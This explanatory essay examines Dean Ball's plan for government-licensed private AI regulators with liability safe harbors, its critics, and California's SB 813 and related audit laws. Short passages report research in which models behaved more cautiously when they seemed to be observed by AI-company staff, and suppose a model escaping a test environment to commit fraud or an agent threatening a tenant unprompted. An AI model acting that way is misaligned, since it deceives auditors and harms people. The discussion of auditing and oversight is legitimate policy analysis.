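# Dean Ball and proposals for private governance of AI modeled on industry standards bodies

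## What is private governance of AI, and why does Dean Ball argue for it?

In private governance of AI, organizations outside government write rules for AI companies, check whether the companies follow them, and enforce them, with or without government oversight. Dean Ball, a US policy writer who now works for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued since early 2025 for a version that gives government a substantial role. A public commission would license private regulators, which would write safety standards for frontier developers (the few companies that build the most capable AI models) and certify those that comply. California's legislature took up a similar bill in 2025 and passed it into law in 2026, but without the legal protection that Ball considers the main reason for a company to join.

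The plan uses older tools, including standards, certification and self-regulatory organizations. A standard is a written specification that someone can use to check a product or company. A lamp's plug fits the socket because the makers of both follow the same standard. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or company meets a standard, like the organic label on a carton of milk. A self-regulatory organization makes and enforces rules for the members of an industry. The industry usually pays for it, and a public agency often oversees it. One example is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

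Tort liability is the duty to pay for injury or loss that one has wrongfully caused, and victims enforce it by suing. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked must pay a customer who slips and breaks a wrist. A safe harbor protects those who meet a stated condition from liability. A US video site, for instance, generally owes nothing for pirated clips users upload if it removes them when the copyright owner complains. Under Ball's plan, a certified AI company would be protected from tort suits over what customers do with its models.

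### Ball's career and his interest in the outcome

Ball worked on state and local policy at think tanks before he turned to AI. He started his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, around the start of 2024 and became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. In early 2025 he became a consulting fellow at Fathom, a new nonprofit, to study private governance, and explained why in a *Hyperdimensional* essay, "On Private Governance". He published the full proposal that April in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

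The same week, Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser. He told Hyperdimensional readers that the proposal was his own view and not necessarily the administration's. He was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. In August 2025 he left for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and also returned to Fathom. On July 6, 2026, he joined OpenAI to head a new team, Strategic Futures.

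Several of these roles give him an interest in whether the idea succeeds. OpenAI is a likely buyer of certification and would be among the companies that gain legal protection from it. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that his team there works on proposals for legislation. The company itself spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a watchdog group's critical profile of him. Fathom is the main advocate of private governance. Ball's own *Biography* also lists advisory work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI companies. Ball has named both among the groups from which an auditing field could grow, which makes them possible sellers of certification.

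Ball published his paper arguing for private governance fifteen months before he joined OpenAI, so the idea can't have come from that job, though he was already a Fathom fellow when he wrote the paper. He most recently restated his case in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published in late June 2026, after he had accepted the OpenAI job but before he started. He says that nobody at OpenAI approves his writing in advance, and also that he doesn't expect to disagree starkly with its leaders.

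### Regulatory markets, the source of the idea

Ball credits the core of his plan to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark has an interest in the plan because, as Ball points out, Anthropic would come under it. Hadfield and Clark released a first version of their paper in December 2019 and a fuller preprint in 2023. The journal article, Hadfield and Clark (2026), appeared in *Regulatory Markets*.

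They start from two failures. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal commands into technical requirements for AI. Governments have mostly responded by relying on private standards bodies. This creates the second failure, a democratic deficit, because industry experts then make choices about fairness or acceptable risk that should belong to people voters can remove.

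Hadfield and Clark propose dividing the work between government and private regulators. Government sets the outcomes, which can be numbers, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or principles, such as a ban on hiring practices that put protected groups at an unjustifiable disadvantage. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes, and government audits them afterwards. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but they choose which one and can switch. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to lead regulators to invest in new regulatory technology. A private bank regulator might, for example, build machine-learning tools and require its clients to let those tools sample their transactions automatically.

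After leaving the White House, Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was about 65 to 70 percent happy with this model. His 2025 version differs from it in two ways. First, Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to take part, whereas Ball would let developers opt in, with the safe harbor as the reward, though by June 2026 he was open to either approach. Second, he changes who sets the goals. The private bodies would write the standards, and the government commission would review their technical ability without any broad power to make rules. Lawmakers could set measurable targets later, once they had data on real harms. This second change gets less attention, but it removes most of what Hadfield and Clark relied on to fix the democratic deficit.

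### The case against a central regulator

In the first Hyperdimensional essay, Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to govern AI, and that government should generally avoid pursuing objectives it cannot define. Researchers have no formal way to evaluate how safe or reliable a system is, and policymakers ask for "humans in the loop" with little idea of what that means in practice. The first rules will probably be wrong, and somebody will have to rewrite them often. Ball wants to keep that job away from government because a state can imprison people and seize their property, so citizens are right to want its rules to be stable and predictable. A private body is freer to experiment because it has no such powers. This is a better argument than the usual complaint that bureaucrats are slow.

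Europe's experience gives his argument some support. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and left private standards bodies to work out the technical details. That work had begun in May 2023, and Hadfield and Clark wrote that it was expected to finish in 2026.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, objected that a government that waits for clarity may act too late, while one that acts early can learn from its mistakes. Ball answered that early laws commit countries to an approach that is hard to change. He said models that keep learning after release would need quite different oversight from models that only have longer memories, and he did not want to legislate for either before knowing which would arrive. He has changed his position in response to new evidence, though. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed, but supported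 its more modest successor, SB 53, after OpenAI's first "reasoning" model persuaded him that dangerous capabilities were closer than he had thought.

The larger problem is that private regulators would be ignorant too. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball accepts as legitimate the criticism that they would at first mostly check developers against the developers' own safety plans. He replies that developers are best placed to write the first drafts and that auditors would learn quickly on the job. Perhaps they would, but this supports having rules that can be revised more than it supports having a private body revise them.

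His next argument, about lobbying, draws on public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with incentives of their own. Economists in that field usually worry about capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, but Ball worries more about lobbying by other groups. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, financiers and media companies, and a single agency with power over AI would give all of them one place to lobby. They might ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. An agency set up to prevent catastrophes would then end up protecting jobs. Ball accepts that a society may decide to protect jobs, but he thinks legislatures should make that choice openly. He also asks why Americans, who distrust monopolies nearly everywhere else, take it for granted that government should have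 a monopoly on regulation.

The danger is real, but a central agency is not its only cause. Ball's own examples in the 80,000 Hours interview are Nevada and Illinois laws that bar chatbots from providing mental health services, and state legislatures passed those without an AI agency. His remedy also weakens the argument somewhat. He would have the statute forbid his licensing commission to consider anything beyond a short list of harms, but if a statute can limit a commission this way, it could presumably limit an agency too. Private bodies also have a capture problem. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to Ball by an acquaintance of his at Truth on the Market, discusses private verifiers under a heading about "illusions of independence".

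Ball also argues that overseeing AI will require heavy use of AI, and that agencies adopt new technology late. He adds that Congress underfunds work that both parties want. His example in the 2025 paper is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. The bureau had bipartisan support, but its computer systems were antiquated and it faced a possible budget cut. Philanthropists, by contrast, were already eager to pay for AI governance.

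The evidence that government pay and hiring practices keep experts away is mixed, and Ball himself supplied the best counterexample. He grants in a footnote that the British and American AI Safety Institutes had, by most accounts, hired able experts despite government pay scales and slow recruitment, so he leaves hiring off his list of problems unique to government. A year later, What Should Be Done puts pay back near the top of the list. By then he could also point to the American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Senior officials had dismissed its new head, a veteran of OpenAI and Anthropic, within days, and had reportedly ordered its staff to stop work for much of a security crisis over new models. But the center had found an expert, so the episode shows political interference rather than difficulty hiring. An administration willing to treat its own center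 this way could also pressure the commission that licenses private regulators.

The last argument in this group is about trust. Developers need to tell one another about dangers and fixes, but competitors who share information risk an antitrust investigation, and they fear that a government regulator would use the information against them. Ball concludes that a neutral private body is better placed to pass it along. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already does this under an information-sharing agreement it announced in March 2025. It did so without a license or a safe harbor, so its example supports having a go-between but is weak evidence for private regulators. Companies may be no more candid with a body that can revoke their legal protection than with a government agency. Government could also ease the antitrust fear directly. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's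 *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball showed interest in a letter from the Federal Trade Commission promising not to treat narrow coordination on a slowdown as a cartel.

### The case against governing by lawsuit

If legislators do nothing, tort law governs AI by default. Ball accepts much of this. He thinks a company should face lawsuits if its model escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding strangers. But he objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses the product, the approach SB 1047 took. He points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and says AI is becoming the same kind of infrastructure.

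Ball illustrates the point with a parable in which someone in a world of apes finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and starts selling it. He asks whether the seller should be held responsible for everything anyone does with that intelligence. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball doubts that this test can mean much for a product that can assist with almost any human act.

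He also has practical complaints about tort liability. Most tort cases settle or are dismissed, so they create no precedent. In the few that reach trial, judges and juries who lack expertise would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order the accidents happened to occur. Plaintiffs go after the richest defendant. Only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal vaccine injury compensation program.

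The parable proves less than it seems to, because SB 1047 relied on negligence. By Ball's own account of that rule, a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable, whatever its customers did. The uncertainty he describes is still real, since no one can say what reasonable care means until courts have ruled. The vaccine comparison is weaker, because the vaccine program pays victims out of a fund and Ball's outline has none. A certified developer would still be liable for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, but if it had been merely careless, a person harmed by someone's misuse of its model could sue only the misuser. Ball himself mocked the idea that this is enough in the 80,000 Hours interview, joking that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda over an engineered pandemic. He was also much more favorable to lawsuits in that interview than in the paper, saying they would probably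 be an important part of governing AI because they make companies bear the cost of harms and because Americans settle large public questions in court.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Ball answers the democratic objection least well. He limits his private regulators to physical injury and loss of property, harms that nobody favors, and leaves fights between economic interests to legislatures. But people who agree about the harm still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. Ball says, for example, that he objected "vociferously" to some restrictions Anthropic built into its Fable model in 2026, while agreeing that caution was prudent.

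Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Their makers cannot monitor how people use them or stop users from removing the safeguards, but the models spread the technology widely and help open science. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Ball calls deciding what to do about frontier open-weight models "a difficult matter of both technocracy and politics", and he says this decision is one of the functions of a governance regime. If private regulators wrote standards that no open-weight model could meet, they would largely settle a political question without a vote by any legislature.

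In the first Hyperdimensional essay, Ball wrote that private governance means trusting the AI field, including the companies and their investors, to help govern itself. He acknowledged that this hands over a great deal of power, but called it "a risk worth taking." In return, he wanted clear transparency rules, so that the public could hold the field to account, and clear government oversight of the private bodies. He had joined Fathom partly to find out how that oversight should work.

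## How would Ball's licensed private regulators work, and where could they fail?

Ball described how the system would work in the last part of his April 2025 paper. To get a license from the government commission, a private regulator must have technical and legal credibility and show that it is independent of the industry. A developer that wants legal protection picks a regulator, shows that it meets that regulator's published standards, and is then audited about once a year. The regulator can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops complying. The commission also audits the regulators, and can revoke the license of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

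A federal commission would include officials who know about AI, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and outsiders appointed by Congress and the president. A state version might include the attorney general and the heads of public research universities. The commission could investigate the regulators and the companies they certify.

Ball wants several competing regulators. He expects competition to keep the rules from growing steadily more complex and expensive, and to let regulators try new methods, such as AI agents that monitor a developer. Regulators could also specialize. If somebody founded one for open-weight models and the commission licensed it, it might write standards just for those models, which would ease the worry that general standards could shut them out.

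The scheme would also compete with existing law, because developers who find ordinary liability less of a burden can stay out. Ball describes this as a kind of market test, but only developers take part in it. They might all join because the scheme burdened them less than liability, even if it left the people harmed by their models worse off.

### What the shield covers

The safe harbor covers only tort claims over misuse by other people, and it does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. People could still sue under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. Developers would also remain liable for ordinary corporate matters, such as workplace injuries, and for harm from their own use of their models.

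Courts would still have to decide what counts as misuse. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to collect overdue rent, and the agent threatens the tenant without being told to. The landlord arguably did not misuse the agent, so the tenant's claim against the developer should survive, but the developer would probably argue that the landlord's instructions invited the threat. This question will come up more often as agents do more on their own.

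Ball also offers weaker versions of the shield. The full shield could apply only below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the limit, the developer would have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the court would assume the developer was careful unless the victim proved otherwise. A legislature could also replace the full shield with that presumption for every claim. Ball accepts that some companies might then decline to join. He also notes that a dollar limit poses a practical problem, because somebody neutral would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

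### The guard against lenient regulators

If developers choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a regulator loses its license, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. In his example, companies A and B both pick the most lenient regulator. B's poorly supervised models cause a major harm, the commission revokes the regulator's license, and A loses its protection too. That risk should lead A to avoid lenient regulators in the first place. Ball calls the mechanism a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

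In a hypothetical case, a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $40 million a year and can choose between two regulators.

| | Strict regulator | Lax regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost of certification | $15 million | $5 million |
| Yearly risk that the regulator loses its license | 1% | 5% |
| Yearly saving before counting that risk | $25 million | $35 million |

Let L be the cost to the developer, in millions of dollars, of losing its protection. The strict regulator costs 15 + 0.01L a year, and the lax one costs 5 + 0.05L. These are equal when L is 250, so the lax regulator is cheaper unless losing protection would cost more than $250 million. The protection is worth $40 million a year, so the developer would have to go without it for more than six years to lose that much from lawsuits alone. Ball does not say how quickly a developer that lost its protection could move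 to another regulator. If it could do so within months, the threat of losing protection would be weak.

The commission may also hesitate to revoke a license, because there are only a few frontier developers and one revocation might strip protection from half of them. If this reluctance cuts the lax regulator's risk from 5% to 2%, the break-even figure rises from $250 million to $1 billion. A smaller penalty that the commission was willing to use, such as a fine on the regulator, might deter more than revocation.

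Weakening the shield to preserve victims' claims could push developers toward the lax regulator, unless the commission refused to license it. Suppose the developer gets only a rebuttable presumption, and this removes a third of its expected liability, or about $13 million a year. Joining the strict regulator would then cost the developer more than it saves. Only the lax one would still be worth joining, as long as losing protection would cost less than about $167 million.

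### How to reward a private regulator

The example takes the regulators' behavior as given. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study what would make a private regulator do good work. In their model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. Those that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good tools and staff. In the main simulation, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does. Companies can tell whether their regulator is good, but the government can't.

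In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not keep companies safe. Companies behave well when they face a good regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and never recovers the cost of its tools. Regulators then stop investing in them, and the companies go back to unsafe practices.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator an amount g and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe behavior. Being a good regulator costs an extra c. If companies are careful only under a good regulator, a good regulator earns g − c, while a poor one loses its payment and earns nothing. Good oversight is therefore worthwhile for a regulator whenever g is larger than c. If g is much larger, however, regulators keep investing in oversight even where the risks are low and society would prefer faster progress.

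Ball's revocation rule works in a similar way, because a regulator keeps its income unless the commission finds it was negligent. The model still gives his plan only limited support, because it makes oversight compulsory, while Ball's 2025 version was voluntary, and it relies on public money, which his outline doesn't include. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), adds a result that matters for frontier AI. The payments did less good in a market of about ten firms than in the main simulations, which had 50 AI companies.

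The model also compares private regulators with a government agency that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The agency deterred more unsafe behavior but slowed companies down where the risks were low. Private regulators balanced safety and speed better overall because they stopped investing where oversight wasn't working. That advantage comes largely from assuming that the agency never relaxes its oversight. The recommended payments work only if the government can find out for itself what the regulators missed, so it would need its own experts watching AI companies.

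### The 2026 revision

By June 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they handle severe risks. These laws gave Ball a more concrete place to start. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he proposes that government-licensed auditors first check whether developers follow their own frameworks. The auditors would also examine how developers control the use of AI to build better AI. Ball no longer insists that private bodies write the standards, and says he is neutral on whether they or a government agency eventually do so.

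He also imagines separate auditors for cyber risks, biological risks and AI-driven research. If each risk has a single auditor, a developer cannot shop around for a lenient one, but without the competition he relied on in 2025, nothing pushes that auditor to keep its prices low or innovate.

Both versions regulate the company rather than each model. In 2025, Ball pointed out that rules based on a model's size or computing power go out of date quickly, and that developers update their models almost weekly. The Hyperdimensional essay adds that models may soon change in real time and differ from user to user, and that some dangers come from systems a developer uses only internally. The 2025 shield never covered internal use, so a safe harbor for customer misuse would be a poorly matched reward for handling internal use well.

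The largest change is in the incentives. Government could now require certification, reward it with a safe harbor, or buy only from certified companies. Ball also expects large corporations to avoid uncertified developers, and insurers to be reluctant to cover them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded AVERI, told Fortune that business customers might demand audits (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). In the invented example, these incentives would raise the cost of losing certification, perhaps far above $250 million, and make the strict regulator the better choice. They would also give the commission more reason to hesitate before revoking a license.

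### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, likes the general direction of the plan but raised several problems with the 2025 version. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he first argues that a developer that believes its next system will transform the world could opt out, because it would hardly fear a lawsuit that might take years. He concedes that these cases are rare but thinks that many of the worst outcomes are concentrated in them. In a later article for The Dispatch, *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he adds that private regulators would have no legal power to stop a reckless release.

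Compulsory certification would largely solve this problem, because a company could not operate at the frontier without it. Ball now accepts that option, but he hasn't chosen it over voluntary certification, which would still let companies leave.

Leicht also expects secrecy to undermine the scheme. A government that sees advanced models as strategic assets might exempt them, on the grounds that private auditors could leak what they learn. The leading developers would then escape the rules that bind everybody else. The government could instead impose strict security requirements on the auditors. Leicht prefers this, but the requirements would make new regulators expensive to start and would let officials influence which ones exist.

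This objection looks stronger after the events of 2026. Ball recounts that the Trump administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model that June over security fears, and that an executive order set up a testing program that relies on classified work. He replies that security agencies should keep testing models and working with developers, but are badly suited to regulating them. He doesn't explain in this reply what would stop a government from exempting the companies it works with most closely.

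Leicht also argues that the 2025 plan depends on developers continuing to fear tort law. If legislators made liability more predictable, developers would have less reason to seek certification, so supporters of the plan would have a motive to leave a bad system alone. New industries without a safe harbor would also suffer under that system. Leicht quotes Ball as replying that he "rejects the casino" of random liability, and answers that the plan preserves it. The 2026 version improves on this, because government contracts, insurance and customer demand would still reward certification if tort law became more reasonable.

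The last objection is that government would lose the ability to step in. Officials can't know which future model will need their attention unless they study today's models, which private auditors would also be doing. Leicht fears that legislators will see little reason to pay for the same expertise twice. He would accept private governance only if government built up its own expertise alongside it.

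In *What Should Be Done*, Ball treats the division of labor as an advantage because it would free scarce public resources for fixing software vulnerabilities and defending against biological threats. That work is useful, but it would not teach officials much about what happens inside AI companies. Leicht's argument is stronger, and the work of Bova and colleagues supports it. If a commission cannot tell when an auditor has missed something, it cannot use the threat that Ball's scheme depends on.

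### Companies that grade themselves

Fathom, Ball's closest ally, wants a different starting point from his 2026 plan. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets safety outcomes, and private bodies called independent verification organizations check whether they are met. Fathom's Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, criticizes transparency laws for leaving developers "grading their own homework". It calls for testing the products themselves, as crash tests do for cars, instead of auditing whether a company kept its word.

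The difference matters because a developer could pass Ball's first audits by promising little and keeping the promise. Ball's defense is that developers know the most, time is short, and government has no better standard ready. These are fair reasons to start with the companies' frameworks, but much weaker reasons to grant legal immunity at that stage, since the 2025 paper offered immunity in return for a heightened standard of care.

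The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the related objection that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them, which gives those bodies a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

Ball never says outright who would fund the regulators. In his 2025 paper he mentions philanthropists but also expects regulators to compete on cost, which suggests that developers would pay fees. The safeguards he lists deal with employees, and include making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. None removes a regulator's incentive to keep a client. The only check he offers on that incentive is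 the threat of revoking the regulator's license, and *What Should Be Done* does not address the question.

Ball is one of more than 40 people who co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable ones. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation. These ideas may not be Ball's, since the paper says that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. AVERI led the work, and Fortune lists Fathom among AVERI's funders.

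### Whether auditors can measure safety yet

Even an honest, independent auditor needs methods that work. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor does | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with limited private information | Achievable, with early pilots done |
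| 2 | Spends months or more on systems and company practices, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment |
| 3 | Works with the company for years, with full access to its models | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, with the aim of ruling out deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Most outside testing in late 2025 did not reach even level 1. Evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary users, and they tested a model once, even though developers kept changing it. They also paid little attention to how companies made decisions.

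Brundage and colleagues support Ball's focus on the company. An auditor who checks only the flagship product may miss a riskier internal model, and a safe model can become dangerous when the developer connects it to new tools. But they warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, which is an argument against the yearly audits in Ball's 2025 outline. In his 2026 essay, Ball suggests continuous audits assisted by AI, and admits that these will require substantial technical innovation.

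In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that an audit team must match the development team role for role. Such a team would be hard to staff for even one frontier developer. Chiodo also worried that evaluators who work alongside a company's employees become their friends and find it harder to criticize them.

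Audits could also mislead if models treat auditors differently from ordinary users. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones do not, which makes it harder for an auditor to tell whether a good result reflects how the model treats ordinary users.

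With today's methods, a developer could mislead its auditor, pass, and receive the safe harbor. Ball's plan removes that protection from a deceitful developer, but only if someone discovers the deceit. If the auditor missed it, the commission or an injured person's lawyers would have to find it.

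## What became of the idea in SB 813 and in later plans?

California Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. On March 26, a month before Ball published his full proposal, McNerney replaced that text with a plan for multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), private bodies that the attorney general would license to certify AI. Ball and Hadfield both praised the bill in the press release announcing it, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

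### A wider shield than Ball's

In the March 2025 text, certification was an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the victim proves the defendant was careless. It covered every claim for injury or property damage except those involving intentional misconduct. Ball's safe harbor is limited to misuse by other people and has more exceptions.

The bill also protected more companies than Ball's plan, under which only developers get the safe harbor. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, gives the example of a fleet owner who notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could sue neither the fleet owner nor the developer, though Ball's plan would still let them sue the fleet owner.

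| | Ball's paper, April 2025 | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who licenses | A government commission | The attorney general | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| What certification covers | The developer | Unclear: developers, their models and applications, or both | No state-backed certificate; licensed bodies assess AI systems and models |
| What the developer gains | No tort liability for misuse by others, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | A defense to all injury and damage claims except for intentional misconduct | A court can take an audit into account |
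| How a license is lost | Negligent oversight; all clients then lose their protection | A misleading or ignored plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, or significant harm from a certified model | Under procedures due by 2028, which must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and security lapses, among other things |

The March bill did not specify what would happen to the clients of an MRO that lost its license, so Ball's main safeguard against lenient regulators was missing or, at best, implied.

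### Who supported and opposed the bill

Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organizations could qualify as MROs, and that it was one of them.

Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care", to the choice of the attorney general's office, which it said lacked technical expertise, and to the exclusion of industry from MROs. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and that victims should not lose their rights because an MRO's standard was bad.

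The committee's staff favored independent evaluation but not immunity. They warned that companies deploying certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, since a company that didn't know of a danger could hardly have intended the resulting harm. They also noted that the bill defined an MRO circularly, as a body designated as an MRO, and let each MRO audit its own independence.

A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, while independent experts could keep standards current and remain accountable to government. According to the bill's findings, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification would become a selling point and start "a race to the top". These are good reasons to want expert standards, but they don't answer the staff's objection that MROs competing for clients could win business by lowering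 their standards.

### How the shield disappeared

McNerney gave up much of the liability protection after the April hearing. Under the May 2025 version, certified developers were presumed to have taken reasonable care, but a victim could rebut that presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The attorney general would also write conflict-of-interest rules. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption might lead to more lawsuits and make them more complicated. The committee held the bill on May 23, stopping it for the year.

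The bill returned in January 2026 with no liability protection. MROs became independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a new state commission would license them. Each applicant would propose its own definition of acceptable risk, and the commission could not modify an applicant's plan, so private bodies would have drafted the most political part of the scheme. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

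By June, McNerney had moved the job of setting standards from the private bodies to the commission. In August, after fiscal staff estimated ongoing costs in the tens of millions of dollars, legislators dropped the commission as well.

### What the law does

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. Some online trackers are out of date. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), for example, prints the enacted text below a summary that still describes the abandoned commission.

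The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for IVOs. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do something close to this.

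The law lets companies pay market rates to the IVOs that assess them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents an IVO from selling a favorable report outright, but an IVO that gives unfavorable ones may still lose its clients.

Newsom signed a companion bill the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, which the agency must set up by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year after the audit before taking such a job.

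Opposition fell as the legislation shrank. The final Senate analysis listed Anthropic, Fathom and the advocacy group Encode in support, and only the Business Software Alliance against. OpenAI also backed both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The alliance feared that the clause about lawsuits would, in practice, create an expectation that developers get the voluntary audits. If the alliance is right, that clause may be the strongest incentive left in the law to get an audit, because developers would worry about how not having one would look in court.

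### Required audits in Illinois and a draft in Congress

Illinois took almost the opposite approach. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

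The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) summarizes the Illinois requirements. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs and reports any material departures from the law. It also assesses the company's internal controls and discloses its own conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

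Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. California will designate qualified auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Each state has passed about half of a working system. A developer in Illinois could choose an IVO from California's list if it found the list useful, but neither law requires it to.

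Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined the two halves in the Great American AI Act, which they released for comment as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one for checks twice a year. The IVO would verify compliance and judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate.

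That second task goes beyond the first stage of Ball's 2026 plan, in which auditors would check only whether developers kept their own promises. Because the audits would be compulsory, the draft doesn't need a liability shield to attract developers. The center would read the audit results, refer problems to the attorney general and test models itself, so government would keep some of the expertise that Leicht fears it would lose. But the administration removed the center's new head within days, and how far anyone could rely on its licenses would depend on how independent it was.

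Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger government role. In a June essay he proposed an agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block the release of a model that failed safety tests run by third parties. Anthropic's accompanying framework suggested public or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Neither Ball's plan nor SB 813 deals as directly with the problem of who pays.

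### A standards body modeled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization. Leading AI companies would fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would develop the tests used to decide which models count as frontier models.

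Companies would submit those models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later be required for releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

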